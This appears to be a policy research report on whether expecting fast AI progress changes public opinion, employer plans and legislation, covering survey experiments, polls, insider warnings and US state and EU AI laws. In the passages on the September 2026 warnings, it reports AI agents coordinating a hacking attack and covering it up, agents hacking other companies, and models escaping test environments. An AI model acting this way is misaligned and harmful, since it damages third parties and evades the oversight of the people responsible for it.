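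Ladreit's design makes a null result more likely, though. The control group had also just read about mass layoffs, with no stated cause, so the comparison measures only the effect of learning that machines were responsible. Close to three quarters of the control group supported retraining and financial help, which left limited room for an increase.

An average effect can also hide opposite changes in different groups. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect employment. The findings made people less worried on the whole, since most had feared that total employment would fall. But they shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what people had believed about the future of work. A campaign that tells everyone the same thing could therefore win some supporters for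 preparation and lose others.

### Statements that say what to do

The largest of these experiments, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), found clearer effects on policy. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read one of three fictitious political statements about automation and AI, and a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

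In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how much each statement changed that share and the share of people who gave job losses as a reason for their answer.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

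These effects are modest, but the experiment was large enough to measure them. Menon and Zhang used groups less than a quarter as large, so they could easily have missed an effect like the balanced statement's.

Menon and Zhang gave participants only a forecast, while Battiston and colleagues gave them a politician's forecast and proposed remedy. Participants in the second study who then asked for intervention may have been repeating an argument they had just read. None of the statements depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. The results are therefore evidence that people respond to arguments about AI's harms, but they provide little evidence about whether expecting advanced AI sooner would have the same effect.

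All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps any political talk about AI makes people feel that something should be done. But readers of the pessimistic statement favoured a robot tax significantly more than readers of the optimistic one did.

### Showing people what AI can do

If texts about the future are hard to believe, a demonstration might work better. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model performing the task they did most often at work. The videos changed the workers' support for an automation tax and AI regulation, both of which restrict the technology, but not for ordinary redistribution.

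Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, draw the same distinction between compensating workers for technological change and protecting them from it. This may explain some of the earlier null results, because a researcher who asks only about retraining and basic income will miss workers who have become alarmed and want the machines kept out. Ladreit cites a study by Wu that fits this explanation. In that study, reading about automation made people more supportive of restricting companies' use of new technology but had no average effect on their views of trade or immigration.

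The pattern isn't consistent, however. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) mentions an experiment by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation increased workers' support for redistribution. Ladreit found no increase in support for taxing or regulating firms.

Using AI may have the opposite effect to watching it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who received help from generative AI did not feel more at risk. Afterwards they viewed the technology more positively and were less inclined to limit its use, though they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Both findings can be true, because people may see a model as a competitor when they watch it do their main work task, but as an assistant when it helps them with a task. So a government might not build support for AI safety laws by giving everyone a good chatbot, even if doing so gave people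 a more accurate idea of what AI can do.

### Warnings of extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich studied more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States to test whether talk of extinction reduces concern about the harm AI already does, as some critics fear. According to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), participants worried much more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential threats, and those who had read apocalyptic warnings remained highly alert to these present-day problems.

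That is good news for anyone who wants to warn about both, but it answers only part of the objection, because people can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can pass two laws. If ministers have time for only one AI bill, warnings about extinction might still determine which one they choose, and a survey of individual concern wouldn't detect that.

Campaigners complain instead that these warnings don't lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on existential risk have failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty with exponential growth, and messages that don't connect to their own lives. The last reason fits Ladreit's finding that people worried about jobs in general but not about their own.

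### Stories about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tried to supply that missing connection, though not yet for AI. They built a system in which people write a story about their own lives in which some future event happens. A participant fills in a form about their circumstances, and a language model uses the answers to write an opening and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story. Whenever they pause, the model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

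In the first experiment, 333 people spent about six minutes writing about a long wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to grants for training specialists. In the second, 298 people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment had two comparison groups: one read a story or scenario that experts had written, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personal stories in standard deviations.

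| Topic | Outcome | Compared with the expert text | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | How close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 SD is large for six minutes of writing. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who wrote about the satellite attack would support the policy more strongly than about 70% of those who read the expert scenario.

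Both experiments made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for the policy rose strongly in only one, so feeling close to a danger is evidently not enough to raise support strongly. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects for satellites because the subject is less polarising. In the science experiment, the effect on support came almost entirely from participants who knew little about the subject. The researchers also increased the number of questions measuring support from two to seven, so the better measure may explain part of the difference between the topics.

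AI could turn out like either topic. As with satellites, American parties have not split over how fast AI is improving, but most people have already heard a good deal about it. A natural next test would use a story in which an AI system takes the participant's job. It would also need to measure something people do, and to follow up some weeks later, since the effect of a vivid story may fade. The second experiment asked participants to rate on a slider how willing they were to oppose funding cuts, but did not measure whether they acted.

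Using such a system to build support for preparation also raises an ethical problem. Because participants write the story as if the event had already happened, the system can make an unlikely future feel as close as a likely one. It makes people care without improving their estimate of when advanced AI will come.

### What tax advisers did with better information

Employers, unlike voters, can carry out some preparation themselves. Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll and colleagues emailed Germany's registered tax advisers at more than 80,000 addresses and analysed the answers of 1,736. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Three randomly chosen groups then saw an animated chart comparing their estimates with figures from the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. One group saw the figures for the two less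 skilled occupations, another for the two more skilled, and the third for all four. A control group saw only its own estimates.

Almost everybody had guessed lower than the institute's figures, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. For clerks, 99.3% of participants guessed too low. After seeing the figures, people raised their estimates by an average of 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.1 for advisers and 9.3 for auditors, but many still didn't accept the institute's figures. The advisers changed their minds least about their own occupation.

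Brüll and colleagues then estimated how the new beliefs affected the firms' plans, using only the changes in belief that the random assignment had caused. They calculated the effect of an average-sized change.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Staff they expect to dismiss within three years | 23.1% of employment | No clear effect |
| Staff they expect to hire within three years | 13.6% of employment | No clear effect |
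| Expected growth in revenue | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Expected growth in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected growth in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Plan further training for staff | 76% | About +5 points |
| Plan to adopt AI tools | 71.2% | +9.4 points |

If the delay argument is right, people who learn that AI can do more will prepare more. They did say they would train more and adopt more AI. Plans for specialised training, such as technical courses, rose by 1.7 points. Advisers also became more likely to expect new kinds of work, including writing instructions for AI systems. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner similarly found that employees' willingness to train rose by about five points when they learned how far their occupations could be automated. But Golin and Rauh found little effect on workers' plans to retrain.

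Hiring plans may have stayed the same for good reasons. A person can hold a correct and important belief and still have no reason to change the decision a researcher asks about. In 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a firm that dismissed one might struggle to find another. Some advisers said that clients wanted a person to talk to, and a few clients still bring in a year's receipts in a box. The law reserves many filings for licensed advisers and largely fixes their fees, so a firm with faster clerks can earn more by taking on extra clients.

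The institute's figures also describe what a computer could do with existing technology, not with advanced AI. Accounting software could already handle most of a clerk's tasks before chatbots arrived, so advisers who learned the figures had no new reason to expect human-level AI by 2030. The results show how employers respond when they find they have underrated present technology, the mistake that "capability denial" describes most clearly. A forecast of much stronger systems might have led to bigger changes or to none.

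The new beliefs seem to have made the advisers more optimistic about automation. The share who saw it as an opportunity rose by 5.4 percentage points from about 72%. Most of the advisers were self-employed, so they stood to keep the profits, and they expected to pass very little on in wages. A firm that learns what AI can do may prepare for its own future without helping the clerks whose tasks it automates.

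### Plans and actions

Brüll and colleagues also measured two of the advisers' actions. They offered a link about AI tools for tax work to advisers who had not heard of such tools. In the control group, 80.9% clicked on it, and the change in beliefs raised this by 2.4 percentage points, though clicking a link takes little effort. The researchers also matched the participants to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements for April to August 2025 and found no significant change in whether the advisers had posted a vacancy.

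They conclude that this rules out even moderate effects, but the vacancy figures are less precise than that suggests. Only 1.3% of the control group had posted a vacancy, and the plausible effects ranged from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50, which would be an increase of more than a third. The data do make a collapse in recruitment unlikely, at least in the first few months. Plans to adopt AI may be a better guide to what firms later do, since Menkhoff found that German firms in other industries eventually carried out such plans.

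Voters can be much less likely to act than they say they are. At the end of their survey, Battiston and colleagues let participants choose among three real Change.org petitions, one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

Reading a political statement didn't make people more willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about three points, even though the balanced one had made people more likely to want politicians to intervene. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI changes which policies people prefer but makes them less ready to campaign, and suggest that this is one reason parties avoid the subject.

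They also calculate that 3% of the population would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That estimate seems high, because these people had just spent several minutes thinking about AI and had the link in front of them. The low rate also makes real behaviour hard to study. Even with groups this large, a statement would have to raise actual signing from 3% to more than 4% for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

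## What followed statements by prominent optimists and pessimists

Comparing polls from before and after a famous statement cannot isolate the speaker's influence, because people hear the statement at about the same time as the rest of the week's news. Two polls of 1,000 people can also easily differ by four percentage points by chance, even when opinion hasn't changed. Our World in Data reports that comparable long-run surveys about AI are rare, so polls taken before and after a statement often ask different questions.

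### Two kinds of optimism

An AI "optimist" can be someone who expects fast progress or someone who expects good consequences. These meanings correspond to the scales Morris calls trajectory and valence.

Amodei expects fast progress and thinks it could go very well or very badly. In a January 2026 essay, described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he wrote, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power." Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* (2026) quotes his hope that the essay would "jolt people awake". But he also criticised "doomerism". Kahn (2026) found his remedies more valuable than his warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

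Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is just as critical of the present course but expects much slower progress. He writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all. He still expects AI companies to do damage, though "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

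| Person | Pace of progress | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Fast; said in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away | Mostly good, but supports pacing development |
| Amodei | Fast | Very good or very bad, depending on what people do |
| Hassabis | Fairly fast; has forecast AGI in five to ten years | Mixed; also supports pacing development |
| Marcus | Slow with current methods | Bad; wants a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products |
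| LeCun | About a decade to human-level AI | Mostly good; has long dismissed fears of extinction |
| Newport | Slow | Bad, but short of catastrophe |
| Yudkowsky | Possibly soon, with no date | Extinction |

The labels on the pace scale are relative. LeCun's forecast of a decade overlaps with Hassabis's, but people usually count LeCun among the sceptics, largely because he thinks language models are a dead end.

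### GPT-5 and the talk of a wall

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. Users soon posted examples of its embarrassing mistakes, including a claim that "blueberry" contains three b's, and many complained that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they preferred. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Within a week, Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better.

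GPT-5 fell well short of Altman's description, but AI models' time horizons were rising faster that year than before. People who said AI had hit a wall were comparing GPT-5 more with how it was advertised than with earlier models.

Polls from those months don't show that the public had stopped believing in AI. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed more than 4,400 American adults that August, and Futurism reports that 71% worried about AI putting large numbers of people permanently out of work. About eight weeks after the launch, Bryson Gillette found that 75% of Americans expected someone to develop expert-level AI and 67% expected superhuman AI. But neither survey had a matching one from just before the launch, so the figures could have been higher in July. YouGov asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, which is closer to what Rosenberg claimed people had begun to deny.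 But it asks only twice a year, too seldom to separate the effect of GPT-5 from that of everything else that happened in the same six months.

Also in August 2025, an MIT report said that 95% of companies' generative AI projects had produced no measurable return, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. Someone who decided then that AI was a bubble could have got the idea from him. The best evidence that opinion changed that summer comes from what commentators wrote, and the change may not have extended far beyond them.

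### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people still thought worries about a new virus were overblown. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job and that other office workers should expect the same. He advised readers to start using the best paid models and to build up their savings. The essay got tens of millions of views.

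Marcus replied that Shumer gave no data on how often the new coding systems made mistakes, and that METR's time horizons, which Shumer cited, are based on only a 50% success rate. That is a fair point about reliability, though a model that fails half the time can still take over much of a programmer's work if the failures are easy to spot. Shumer was also easy to criticize because outside testers had failed in 2024 to reproduce the scores he claimed for a model of his own.

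The nearest polls mostly measured whether people liked AI, while Shumer's main claim was about its pace. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse ratings (Fortune, 2026). In a Verasight poll that February, 56% of Americans were anxious about AI's rise (Fortune, 2026). A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) comes closer to Shumer's subject. About half of Americans in that poll said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but they could have formed that impression at any time since ChatGPT appeared.

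Shumer also had competition for the public's attention. Amodei's essay had come out two weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had just released new models, and Anthropic was about to fall out publicly with Hegseth over military AI. CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage, found that the safety message Anthropic had been repeating for years resonated only after the company clashed with the US government.

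Still, an essay can change what some people do without noticeably changing the results of a national poll. If Shumer's essay had led one American adult in a thousand to save more, that would be about 270,000 people, but a survey of 1,000 adults would include, on average, only one of them.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and added, according to The Washington Times (2026), "This is not a marketing stunt." The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, said Coxon was right. In his post, reprinted by TechSpot (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and admitted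 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, as Fortune (2026) noted, but most of them had criticised OpenAI. This time, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. His warning got 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, and The Daily Wire (2026) lists Fox, NBC News, TIME and Variety among the outlets that covered him. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had not said what people should do about it. Coxon had told Fox the day before that countries had to cooperate to avoid an arms race, but that is advice for governments.

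Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". More than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence. Coxon can't have prompted the best-known American proposal, Sanders and Casar's bill, because it was announced on 3 September, five days before he resigned, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

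Anyone following the news already had reasons to be alarmed. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), outside researchers reported in late August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack and tried to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their agents had hacked other companies. A poll taken after 8 September therefore measured the reaction to the summer's hacking incidents as well as to Coxon and Hubinger.

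SmarterArticles argues that the warnings did change opinion. It cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity, and a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September 2026 in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this. But the 63% is made up of 26% who saw only a moderate risk, 20% who called the risk significant and 17% who thought destruction almost certain. Counting only the last two groups gives 37%, so the polls could equally suggest that belief in the danger fell by 16 points.

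Answers to more comparable questions barely changed. In late September 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports almost the same share as Pew's February poll. Attitudes were also worsening before the resignation. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI that year after two years of improving attitudes.

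Coxon's main fear did not displace older ones either. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves.

SmarterArticles also says that "nothing happened" in response to the warnings, and that people kept worrying without acting. Its most vivid evidence is a march in London that drew about 300 people, which the organisers called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. But the march was on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him.

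### Three replies

The day after Coxon resigned, Newport answered in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program wrapped around a language model. The program sends the model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, updates the description and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport attributes the danger to a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue, and that Congress may need to step in.

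The claim about revenue seems doubtful, since customers will presumably pay more for an agent that can work alone for longer. A reader objected separately that a Meta model and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped from test environments. If so, the problem extends beyond two companies with strange beliefs, and restraining them would not remove it.

Ball's Prospect article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asked why a junior researcher had caused such a stir by repeating warnings that Stephen Hawking and others had made for years. Ball suggested that it may have been one warning too many for people already uneasy about AI. He also complained that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks years of storytelling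 by the industry have taught people to react this way.

Ball is right that a few insiders do not speak for the whole field. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers suggest they are not concerned about an existential threat. But Ball's account of why people believe the warnings doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. The public may also be less deferential than he supposes, because 74% of Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

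Futrelle's article in The Nation relied less on the insiders. Futrelle compared the hacking incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one probably means there is an infestation, and treated Coxon's warning as confirmation. Futrelle wrote that the agents were persistent and well coordinated, though they had not shown superhuman intelligence. Seven months earlier, Kagan-Kans had named The Nation among the magazines that dismissed AI. Futrelle's article shows that an audience on the left was hearing a different argument, though it doesn't prove that the magazine's readers have changed their minds.

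Newport and Futrelle disagree about how seriously to take the prospect of superintelligence, yet both want the government to restrain the companies.

### Why company warnings sound like marketing

Axios observes that most people use AI as a smarter search engine, while staff at the leading companies work with new models weeks before release and see early data on later ones months ahead. As a result, the companies are often warning about progress that outsiders can't see. Many people who hear that today's AI will transform their lives find little sign of it in their own experience. When the companies say that future AI will be far more powerful and dangerous, people ask why they are racing to build it. Critics conclude that the companies are either hypocritical or using fear as advertising.

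Amodei answers that a careful company should build the most powerful AI before less careful rivals do. That may be sincere, but it is also convenient. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. It quotes a former technology executive who called AI CEOs' warnings "part fundraising", and a consultant who said some executives thought the warnings reflected genuine concern. In the New York Times guest essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport accused the companies of solemnly describing the harm their models will do while acting helpless to prevent it.

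A company's sincere warning about its own model can be weak evidence of danger if the company would probably have issued it even if the model were safe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's unreleased model is dangerous. The company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, because warnings also attract investors. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate only from 10% to 14%. Suppose also that a particular researcher would resign in protest 20% of the time if the model were dangerous and 2% of the time if it were safe. The resignation alone should raise the estimate from 10% to 53%.

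These invented numbers may help explain why Coxon drew so much attention when Amodei had been saying similar things for years. But a resignation can also mislead. If 100 such researchers decided independently, at least one would resign 87% of the time even if the model were safe, so news that someone had resigned should raise the listener's estimate only to 11%. An outside investigation, like the one into the Hugging Face attack, gives the public better evidence because people can judge it without guessing at anyone's motives.

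Some of the doubt comes from the way researchers talk. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, presumes they are sincere but finds their calm bizarre. Most people who saw a serious chance of extinction next year would be frantic, but Hubinger reported his 10% as if it were "a fun little factoid". Protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates leave no doubt that they are sincere. But people generally believe a doctor who delivers a grave diagnosis calmly, and Hubinger would probably have been easier to dismiss if he had sounded frantic. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans said the AI leaders who issued warnings believed their own warnings.

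### Whom people trust about AI

In October 2025 the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) gives the share who trusted various people to tell them the truth about generative AI:

| Messenger | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
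| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| My own CEO (employees only) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| CEOs in general | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| Government leaders | 24% | 28% | 29% | 38% | Not asked |

CARMA likewise found that academics were the most trusted sources on AI, while chief executives were among the least trusted, even though they made up almost half of the commentators in the coverage. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, university researchers were among the most trusted. One in five respondents trusted nobody, as did 26% of those who knew most about what AI can do.

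Being trusted is different from being persuasive. Friends and family rarely know anything about unreleased models, so they mostly repeat what they have heard elsewhere. People can also agree with a forecast from someone they would not trust. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He may have persuaded some of them, but others probably already feared for those jobs.

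There is much less evidence on whether the same warning works better from a different speaker. Trippenbach and colleagues describe how earlier high-profile warnings failed to mobilise the public, which suggests that fame alone isn't enough. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes identical surveys of a Harvard audience before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Surveying the same people before and after one event excludes most of the outside news that complicates national polls. But people who go to a talk about that book are hardly typical, and the surveys can't separate the effect of the speakers from that of their arguments.

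A better test would show Coxon's exact words to randomly chosen groups and attribute them to a different speaker in each: a chief executive, a former employee, a professor or a neighbour. Battiston and colleagues' experiment with political statements varied the message but did not vary the speaker in this way.

Campaigners have started using different messengers without waiting for such a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one safety group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. The campaign group ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. A familiar presenter may seem more like a friend than a chief executive does. The figures so far show that such presenters reach far more people, but not whether they change more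 minds.

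## What governments, employers and households have done

If the delay argument is right, governments and households will prepare little while they expect slow AI progress and more once they expect fast progress. The record only partly fits this. Three American states passed AI safety laws while few voters named AI as a priority, and the European Union postponed some of its AI rules a year after its most senior official predicted that AI would soon approach human reasoning.

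### Why three states passed safety laws

California succeeded on its second attempt to regulate advanced AI. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the models down and submit to outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reports that he acknowledged the urgency but wanted rules based on empirical evidence. *California's SB 53 passes the legislature*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. Neither explanation involves disbelief in AI's power, and after the veto Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on the most advanced models.

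SB 53, which Newsom signed in late 2025, follows the group's advice. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies choose their own safety standards, but they must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

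Wiener's office justified the bill by citing "growing evidence" of severe risks, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) went further, telling members that companies were racing to build AGI and that "the finish line may not be far away", though they added that some experts doubted this. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared if AI improves suddenly. Assembly members therefore had access to a version of the delay argument when they passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 the next day.

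The sponsors of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act relied most openly on expected AI progress. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) justified the law by citing the dangers of "near-future AI systems" and a growing belief among experts that the chance to regulate them might soon pass. Assemblymember Alex Bores described the law as New York "seeing around the corner".

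In Illinois, the sponsors of SB 315 talked more about harms that had already happened. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Representative Daniel Didech cited an attack on a water utility and what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting. He also alluded to Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said Illinois would not wait for Congress. She also said that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that she wanted safeguards in place before a catastrophe (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*).

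| Law | Main reasons its sponsors gave | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Growing evidence of severe risks | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Dangers of near-future systems, limited time to act | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Harms already seen, rapid progress, inaction in Congress | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |

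Sponsors choose reasons they think will win votes, so these statements are weak evidence of what the sponsors privately expected. They do show that a legislator could support such a law without believing in AGI. For example, someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could vote for SB 315 because of the water utility.

Politicians can also use news to justify a law they have already written. Newsom later signed SB 813, which sets up independent assessments of AI safety risks. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that "just this week" people had learned that powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity. The bill had already passed the legislature, so that week's news can't explain why McNerney proposed it, although it may have made the bill easier for Newsom to sign.

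### What the companies changed

The companies' influence is clearest in the changes California's legislators made to SB 53. To satisfy the bill's opponents, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

Something similar happened in New York. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with one almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists, who argued that companies needed uniform state laws, had negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to California's. The sponsors won back some of what they had lost, including faster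 incident reports and a new state office that developers pay for.

The industry was divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, even though it requires annual independent audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

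Scott Wisor, whose organisation Secure AI helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company could therefore pass by following an inadequate plan. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a safety plan and an audit begin only in January 2028. That is 18 months after Governor JB Pritzker signed the law. If time horizons kept doubling at METR's latest rate, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

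### Why Europe postponed its rules

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. They were meant to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which the European Parliament adopted the following June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for standalone systems will now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026 as planned.

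Doubt about AI progress is a poor explanation for the European Commission's proposed delay. Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as saying in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it "already next year". The Commission proposed the delay within months of that remark, though the remark doesn't show what the member states' governments believed.

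Missing standards better explain the delay. The Act sets broad requirements, and technical standards tell a company how to meet them, for example by specifying how to test a hiring tool for errors. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* attributes the delay to a mismatch between the Act's timetable and the standards, official guidance and national enforcement bodies it depends on. The Commission had also missed one of its deadlines on high-risk AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure*.

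The effect of industry pressure is hard to separate from that of the missing standards, because the standards were the companies' main complaint. 150sec's *EU's AI omnibus signals shift from regulation to deployment* cites a Reuters report that companies had said they could not comply without clearer standards. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade body, makes the same complaint in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) and says it had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. If companies ask to delay their duties again once the standards exist, the missing standards were probably an excuse.

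Some European officials also feared falling behind. Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, as saying that Europe had to keep up with a changing world. Someone who thought AI was mostly hype would hardly worry about this, so belief in AI's importance may have contributed to the delay.

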